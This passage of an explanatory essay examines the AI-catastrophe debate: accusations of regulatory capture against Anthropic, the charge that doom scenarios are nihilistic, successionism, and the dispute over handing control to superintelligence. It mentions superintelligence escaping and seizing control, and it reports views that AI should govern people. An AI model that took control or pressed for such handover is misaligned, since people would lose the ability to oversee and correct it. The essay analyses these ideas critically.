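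David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He reasons that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and small ones can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% at one with $20 million.

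Sacks is right about how fixed costs work, but their effect depends largely on who has to pay them. A law that covered only the most expensive models would spare nearly all small firms. It would also leave out smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones that anybody can download and modify.

Other critics accused Anthropic of self-interest in different ways. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business didn't need to capture these regulations because it had created them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors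 about a possible market of $30 trillion.

A company that is ahead does have less to lose from a slowdown, because if every company waits 60 days, it is still in front afterwards. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead other companies to be more careful, and he thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. But he admits that by staying ahead, Anthropic also speeds up the whole field.

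A company that waits alone, however, gives up some of its lead. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay could use up about half of it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also paused some product launches and will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

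These steps are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but it is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by taking them, because outsiders don't know how ready it was to begin training in November. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from thieves. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion from its share sale. The report gives no reason for the rise, so it isn't evidence that investors were rewarding caution, but they clearly didn't punish the company for the delay.

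The campaign has so far brought the companies little of what a lobbyist would want. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws, only a voluntary agreement at the White House. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, describes AI leaders in October as a growing political liability. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

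### Why motives can't settle it

The accusations are hard to reconcile. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings help companies avoid binding rules, while Sacks thinks they are a way to get such rules. O'Sullivan also sees the warnings as cover for a race, whereas the subscribers allege an agreement not to race. Each could be right about a particular company at a particular time. But if self-interest can explain a request for regulation as easily as an attempt to escape it, pointing to self-interest doesn't help much in judging whether the regulation is needed.

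Self-interest can explain dismissal of the warnings just as easily. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta, which makes its own AI models, when he complained about speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and start-ups would bear the costs he warns about. He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he said the fear of AI was becoming "a panic". Groups that work on present harms also have a stake, because they may compete with AI safety researchers for grants. Swoboda and colleagues have one too, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023.

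These people may still be sincere. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The employees' opinion deserves more weight than a chief executive's essay, because they have seen the models and their companies would lose money if the employees got their way. But it is still an opinion, and people who joined a company because they feared AI may be quicker than others to see danger.

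Some of the companies' allies in this dispute are also dissatisfied. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. This criticism of Amodei's reasoning would apply whether or not Anthropic had just sold shares.

Sacks's alternative also deserves an answer on its merits. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he prefers product liability to a system of official approval. Under liability, companies don't need a regulator's permission, but they have a reason to be careful because they must pay for the harm they do. This could work well for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It works badly for a disaster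 that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay for all the damage, and it can't work at all if no one survives to sue.

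## Why do some researchers call these scenarios nihilistic?

Several philosophers and other scholars think that stories about superintelligence express or encourage a low opinion of human life. Someone can hold that opinion and still warn about AI in good faith. If nihilism means that nothing matters, the charge fails, because a person who believed that would have no reason to call extinction a catastrophe. Looser versions of the charge are partly right. Some people who build AI have become fatalistic about it, some see ordinary human life as a stage to leave behind, and a few would be glad if machines replaced humanity. These attitudes affect what people do about AI, but they mostly don't help us judge whether Bostrom's argument is sound.

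### What nihilism means

Nihilism in the strict sense is the view that nothing has value or meaning. Moral nihilists apply it to right and wrong, and existential nihilists apply it to the purpose of human life.

Friedrich Nietzsche, the philosopher most closely associated with nihilism, also used the word for something that happens to a society. In his notebooks of 1887, he described nihilism as the highest values losing their value. Europeans had relied on God to guarantee that their lives had a purpose, and he expected many who stopped believing in God to conclude that there was no purpose at all. He called their reaction passive nihilism if they grew weary, gave up and looked for comfort. He called it active nihilism if they energetically tore down the values they no longer believed in, which could make room for new ones.

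Both reactions have rough counterparts in AI. An engineer who expects his work to end human control but carries on because he thinks nobody can stop it is a little like a passive nihilist. One who hopes machines will replace humanity and begin something better is more like an active nihilist.

The scholars with the most developed objections to these scenarios mostly do not call them nihilistic. Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, criticise Bostrom at length, but the nihilism they discuss is that of another philosopher, Ray Brassier. Brassier points out that the sun will die and that, far later, matter itself will disintegrate. He thinks this certain extinction already cancels the meaning people find in their lives.

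Schuster and Woods answer that Brassier relies too much on unsettled cosmology. A simpler reply comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1971 that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our lives won't matter then.

Bostrom thinks human extinction would be an enormous loss and that people should work hard to avoid it, which is close to the opposite of Brassier's view. Schuster and Woods quote a fable of Nietzsche's about clever animals on a remote planet who invented knowledge and then died when their star cooled. Nietzsche wrote that once the human intellect is gone too, "nothing will have happened". Anyone who thinks human extinction would be a catastrophe, as Bostrom does, has to disagree with him.

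The historian Thomas Moynihan shows in *X-Risk* (2020) how recent this disagreement is. For centuries, he argues, educated Europeans assumed that the universe had to be full of life and value, so whatever perished here would reappear elsewhere, and extinction could not be a serious loss. People came to see it as one when they began to suspect that neither nature nor anyone else would preserve what they cared about. Moynihan therefore distinguishes apocalypse, which gives history a final meaning, from extinction, which leaves nobody to find meaning in anything.

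Émile Torres, a philosopher and severe critic of AI doomers, agrees about the starting point in another history of the subject, *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026). Torres writes that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone believed humanity was indestructible, and that even those who thought extinction could happen did not think it could be permanent.

We can't tell from this history what any particular person feels, and someone might campaign against extinction out of vanity. But the history makes the strict charge of nihilism very hard to maintain, because a real nihilist would have no reason to object to a universe full of paperclips.

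### Do the scenarios turn people into spectators?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who used to work on AI ethics at Google, worries that AI is eroding people's confidence in themselves. In an interview with Nautilus about her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, she calls this "a fairly imminent threat to the existential significance of human life". She means that people may stop thinking of themselves as free and responsible, and so stop trying to govern themselves.

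She starts by arguing that a language model reflects human writing as a bathroom mirror reflects a face, and that the reflection has no warmth or depth of its own. People who forget this begin to describe minds and machines in the same terms, usually by lowering their opinion of minds. After her talks, she says, someone in the audience often agrees that AI systems don't really think, but adds that people don't either and merely produce the words others expect. Someone who believes that has little reason to trust human judgement over a machine's.

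Vallor thinks this is dangerous because problems such as climate change require people to reason and decide together. She is frightened by people who believe that "the sun is setting on human decision-making", welcome it, and present it as scientific fact. She criticizes both the cheerful and the gloomy versions of the story because both encourage people to wait and see what the machines will do.

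There is good evidence that some people in the industry think like this. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories and expected a superintelligence to rule over people permanently. The developer said he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". Teslo was struck by how casually he said it.

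Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, believes the attitude is widespread. In a Harvard lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry has largely accepted that machines will replace people as the main force in society. He thinks people expect this because they see it as inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the expectation. Ball published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he presented as his own opinion and not OpenAI's.

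The charge of fatalism therefore holds against some of the people building AI. It also holds against Vinge, who argued in 1993 that nobody could prevent the singularity. It is much less fair to Yudkowsky and Soares, although their forecast is very bleak. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop anyone from building it. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that people can still "hit the brakes", and that doing so might put the world on a good course.

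On the same page, they respond to the suspicion that they are simply gloomy. They describe themselves as more enthusiastic than most about nuclear power, genetic engineering and several other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate predictions. They think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They make an exception for superintelligence because other technologies don't think for themselves or plot ways to escape. Bostrom has also called himself an optimist, though a worried one.

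Even if a speaker isn't fatalistic and recommends action, listeners who hear that everyone will probably die may conclude that there is no point in doing anything. Billet and colleagues' survey offers some reassurance, since Americans who thought the end was near supported more action against global risks. But people may feel able to influence climate policy by voting and still feel unable to influence a handful of AI companies in California.

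Of all these attitudes, fatalism is the most closely connected to whether the forecast is true, because it can help make it true. Suppose four companies would each prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, but each is certain that the other three will. Each then builds one to avoid being left behind, so their certainty helps cause the outcome they predicted. O'Sullivan objects to the story of inevitable superintelligence mainly because it gives power to the people who tell it, but the story would be dangerous even if nobody gained from it.

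Vallor's low estimate of the technology is out of date. She described language models as "mindless toasters that do a lot of cognitive labor without thinking" and said that AI able to do everything a human mind can was nowhere near. She holds that thinking requires experience, so whether today's models think in her sense is still an open question. But they can do far more cognitive labour than they could then, so if she is right about the damage to people's confidence, the temptation to defer to machines has grown.

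### Is mortality a problem to be solved?

Schuster and Woods begin with the word "existential", which Bostrom uses for risks to humanity's survival or potential. The existentialist philosophers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries used it to describe what it is like to live as a particular person with a body, who will die and has no guarantee that anything will turn out well. On their view, people find meaning within those conditions. Because their years are limited, they must decide what to care about, and caring for something matters because they could lose it.

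Schuster and Woods complain that Bostrom wants to abolish the conditions that make this possible. He counts mortality among the problems to solve, and his solution is for people to become something other than human. They find the name of his Future of Humanity Institute ironic, because on his account "the future of humanity is not to be human anymore". As they see it, his plan would replace a precarious form of life with one that a superintelligence calculates and secures, and they doubt that beings this secure would have much left to care about.

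Bostrom's own definitions give these researchers strong evidence. He wants humanity to reach technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology possible. In his 2013 paper, if humanity survives but never gets there, it has suffered an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. Imagine that people live on Earth for another billion years, in peace, with today's technology and lifespans. That future could contain all 10¹⁶ lives that would be lost to extinction in his smaller calculation. Bostrom would still have to classify it with extinction as an existential catastrophe, though many readers would call it a success.

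But wanting to cure ageing doesn't imply contempt for the body. Doctors treat mortality as a problem every day, and nobody thinks they despise their patients. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom dwells on the flesh-and-blood people who die each day. Even with the 1,400-year life expectancy in that paper, people would still be mortal. They could die in an accident or lose someone they loved, so on existentialist terms their lives would not become meaningless. The objection is stronger against plans to copy minds into computers and store backups of them.

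Transhumanists also don't seem to think that life is meaningless. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, informally asked some of them why they held their views. Many said that they were looking for meaning, and Sandberg found them "clearly existentialist in outlook". Schuster and Woods think these transhumanists are confused, because they are using the human condition to try to escape from it. That may be so, but people who search for meaning in the wrong place aren't nihilists.

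Schuster and Woods also draw on Claire Colebrook, a literary theorist who accuses Bostrom of making intelligence the measure of whose life is worth saving. If humanity's value comes from its intelligence, less intelligent people would seem to count for less. The accusation is serious because people have often used a belief in their own superior intelligence to justify conquering or sterilising others.

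Some of Bostrom's writing on human enhancement raises the question of whether he thinks intelligence is valuable in itself. His argument about superintelligence is evidence that he doesn't, since he regards a world run by the paperclip machine as a disaster. If he valued intelligence for its own sake, he ought to welcome a world with so much of it.

A reader could accept everything Schuster and Woods say about mortality and still fear superintelligence, perhaps more than Bostrom does. Schuster and Woods discuss the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote after the Second World War about what modern technology requires of people. Jonas held that "only for the changeable and the perishable can one be responsible". He thought people had no duty to create a utopia or end all suffering, but did have a duty to ensure that there would always be a world fit for human beings to live in. Someone who follows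 Jonas has a reason to prevent extinction and no reason to risk it for a utopia, and would probably reject most of the launch dates in Bostrom's paper.

Schuster and Woods agree with Jonas only in part. They think people should accept that humanity will end one day, and suggest planning about a hundred thousand years ahead instead of for ever. But they don't dismiss the dangers. Writing for CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies ideas about the apocalypse, Schuster says Bostrom has been right to emphasise that existential risks need urgent study, but that he set the terms of that study too narrowly.

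The charge of contempt for mortal life has some force against Bostrom's idea of what humanity is for, especially his view that staying as we are would be a catastrophe, but it doesn't weaken his claim that a superintelligence could take control. A machine whose goals required people's electricity would be equally dangerous to those who accept death and those who hope to live for centuries.

### Are living people reduced to numbers?

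Torres objects to how longtermism adds up happiness. Utilitarians judge actions by the total happiness they produce, so they can seem to value people only as containers for happiness. If so, it matters little who the people are or when they live, and anyone alive today becomes a means to filling the future with as many happy lives as possible.

By Bostrom's calculation of 10¹⁶ future lives, a disaster that killed a billion people now would destroy one ten-millionth of the total, provided humanity recovered. A policymaker who took this literally would find it hard to justify spending much on anything except preventing extinction. According to The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology, Schuster and Woods criticize the assumption that genocides are less important than mass extinctions. They themselves note that Bostrom would not count either the Covid-19 pandemic or the growing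 misery of global heating as a true existential risk.

Bostrom can partly answer this charge. He gives every person alive today the same value as anyone who will ever live, and adding more people doesn't lower that value, just as having a second child doesn't halve a parent's love for the first. But when somebody has to choose between the interests of the living and a tiny improvement in the odds for 10¹⁶ future people, the living will lose nearly every time, even though each of them counts equally.

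The most alarming example in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* is Yudkowsky's 2023 argument in *Time* that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop the largest AI projects. The essay attributes this to his attachment to a vast future in space. It cites a study in which three billion people survive a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, enough to rebuild civilisation and carry on, whereas nobody would survive an AI apocalypse.

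But one can reach Yudkowsky's conclusion without counting future people. A policy that removed a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all eight billion people now alive would save 800 million lives on average. A nuclear war that left three billion survivors would kill five billion. The policy could therefore raise the chance of such a war by up to 16 percentage points without causing more deaths than it prevented on average. Yudkowsky thinks the danger from AI is far greater than 10 per cent, so by his estimate the acceptable risk of war would be higher.

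Many people will find that calculation appalling, with good reason. Both probabilities are guesses, and a government that started a nuclear war to prevent a hypothetical disaster would be killing people who never agreed to the gamble. But these objections apply to any calculation that trades some lives for others, whether or not anybody expects to colonise the galaxy.

Considering only people alive today doesn't reliably protect them. When Bostrom did so in his 2026 paper, he ended up accepting a much larger risk of killing everyone.

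Philosophers who study the ethics of extinction disagree about what would make it bad. Some think the only bad thing would be the suffering and death of the people alive at the time. Others think the loss of everything that might have come afterwards would also be bad, and perhaps much worse. Although the two groups would disagree about whether it would be bad if everyone peacefully decided not to have children, both would think it bad if a machine killed eight billion people against their will.

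The charge therefore holds against anyone who decides what happens to people today based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. It doesn't hold against everyone who fears AI, since most of them need only care whether they and their families will be killed. Torres also worries about humanity's prospects, and thinks the world has got worse over the past decade. The two sides disagree about which dangers deserve attention and what people may do to one another in the name of avoiding them. Neither side can establish how likely a catastrophe is by showing that the other's ethics are bad.

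### Who would welcome replacement?

Some people in technology would not mind if humanity disappeared. *The Wall Street Journal* called them "Cheerful Apocalyptics" in 2025, and their view is usually called successionism. In an interview with Vox that year, Jaron Lanier described a lunch in Palo Alto with young AI scientists who said they would never have a "bio baby". They explained that a human child would make them loyal to people, when they ought to be loyal to the AI of the future. Lanier suspected that at least one of them was using this as an excuse to put off fatherhood.

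Teslo names others. In the essay "The Silicon Man", Ginevra Lily Davis suggests that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose, and that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Davis compares people to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk became interested in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page, but he now makes the same comparison, and has described superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

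This is the version of the charge most likely to convince ordinary readers, and with reason. But successionists aren't nihilists in the strict sense. A nihilist wouldn't care whether the galaxy ended up full of people, full of machines or empty, while successionists care very much. They think intelligence or happiness is precious and that human beings are a poor way of producing it. That can fairly be called contempt for humanity, or at least a startling lack of loyalty to it.

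Some people who say AI might replace humanity don't want it to, and shouldn't be counted as successionists. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", which can sound like a successionist slogan out of context. But he was describing what might happen, and plainly hopes it won't. He left Google so that he could warn people about AI, and signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

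Most people who warn about AI catastrophe oppose successionism, and some attack it more fiercely than their critics do. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which released that statement. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Torres and Hendrycks have very different views of the AI safety movement, but both worry about the same people.

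Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out. Final extinction happens when it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Some writers also count such descendants as part of "humanity". A person could therefore campaign to save humanity from extinction and still not object to a future without human beings, as long as the right successors replaced them. The essay describes this distinction as crucial for understanding Yudkowsky and Soares.

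*Are you just pessimistic?* says that humanity might one day be able to build superintelligence safely if it had a lot more time, and expresses the hope that people will survive "to become more of who we wish to be". It doesn't insist that people stay exactly as they are, only that they survive. A biologist in the distant future might describe both gradual change over many generations and extermination by a machine as the end of *Homo sapiens*, but the difference is important because people who choose to change have a say in what happens to them.

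A consistent successionist would have to say that it would not be a tragedy if everyone alive died next year and a wiser, happier race of machines took over, whereas someone who merely expects or accepts change could still call it one. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to prevent something close to this outcome.

As with the other charges, the answer doesn't affect the forecast very much. Successionists and doomers often agree about what machines will be able to do but disagree about whether the outcome would be good. If successionists became common among the people who build AI, however, Bostrom's scenario would become more plausible, because someone might let the machine take over on purpose as well as by mistake.

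### Should people ever hand over control?

Hardly anyone in the industry openly wants humanity to die out. It is more common to think that people should survive but let a superintelligence make the important decisions, an idea known as handover. An argument about handover became public in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were attacking a view that many people at Anthropic held.

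According to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. Once it's clear that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, it's hard to justify insisting on a human driver. If AI eventually becomes better than people at preventing disasters and curing diseases, refusing to give it control would likewise cause avoidable deaths. Mills also described an old presentation slide, made public in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

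Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson pointed out that he had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

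Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI carry out a particular task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

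The distinction is sensible. A hospital might let an AI system perform kidney transplants if its patients survived more often than a surgeon's. Everyone agrees on what a successful operation is, so the hospital can check the results. Somebody also has to decide who gets the next kidney. An AI system could predict how long each patient would live with it, but no prediction can determine whether a young patient should go ahead of one who has waited longer. People disagree about what would be fair, so the hospital has no agreed standard for checking that decision.

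Vallor once told a leading figure in AI that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's values conflict and can't be measured on a single scale, so people have to negotiate. He replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math." If he is right, choosing a government is a technical problem, and it would be foolish not to give it to the best problem-solver. Vallor's argument implies that skill at a technical task, even a perfect record in surgery, would not give a machine any claim to rule people.

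In practice, the line is harder to maintain than Amodei's statement suggests. A hospital that uses AI for the operations will probably use it to rank the patients too, and administrators who are short of time will tend to accept the ranking. A machine would then be deciding who lives, though nobody had voted for that. In Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment, people lose control in this way. In 2024, Amodei himself imagined laboratories in which AI systems would lead the research and give orders to human scientists, which may still count as a task. He also imagined something that looks a good deal like government: an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values.

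Some readers don't believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Williams also repeats an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. If that is roughly right, many people who warn about losing control to AI would accept losing it to the right AI. But the figure is Teslo's impression, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay, so a proper survey might find something quite different.

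Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, but both are trying to build superintelligence. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He and his rivals have a commercial interest in criticising each other, but nobody has explained in much detail how people would stay in charge of something far more capable than they are.

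In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handover, or giving AI control, but says the alternatives he has heard would either lead to something worse or soon fail. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, a company that rejects handover while building a superintelligence is only postponing the decision, perhaps until it can no longer make it.

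Defenders of handover can say that they care about people, and many obviously do. The essayist Scott Alexander, whom Teslo discusses, would want to be completely sure that a godlike AI was friendly before asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". People in such a world might be healthier, safer and richer than anyone has ever been. The laboratory worker who thought AI rule was inevitable also thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone would die.

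To Teslo, this future looks more like a dystopia. People would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation, and it is hard to see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Musk has predicted that after superintelligence people will be "like pet Labradors", which can live very well but have no say in where the family lives. Nietzsche described a similar future, which he found deeply depressing, in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where the "last men" have given up every difficult ambition for comfort and say that they have invented happiness.

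Both sides think human beings matter. They disagree about whether it is enough for people's lives to go well, or whether people must also run their own affairs, even if they sometimes do it badly. Someone who thinks welfare is enough can regard permanently handing control to a kind machine as the best thing that could happen. But people who think self-government is part of what makes human life worth living could call it an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's own definition, because humanity would have permanently lost the power to decide what to become. The definition refers to humanity's "potential", which doesn't settle which view is right.

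People can also take back most of the tasks they delegate. If self-driving cars turn out to be dangerous, a government can ban them and people can drive again, if they still know how. But people may not be able to take back control from a superintelligence, and their grandchildren, who had no part in the decision, would have to live with it too. Even someone who is fairly sure that the machine is benevolent therefore has a reason for caution, because people might not be able to correct a mistake.
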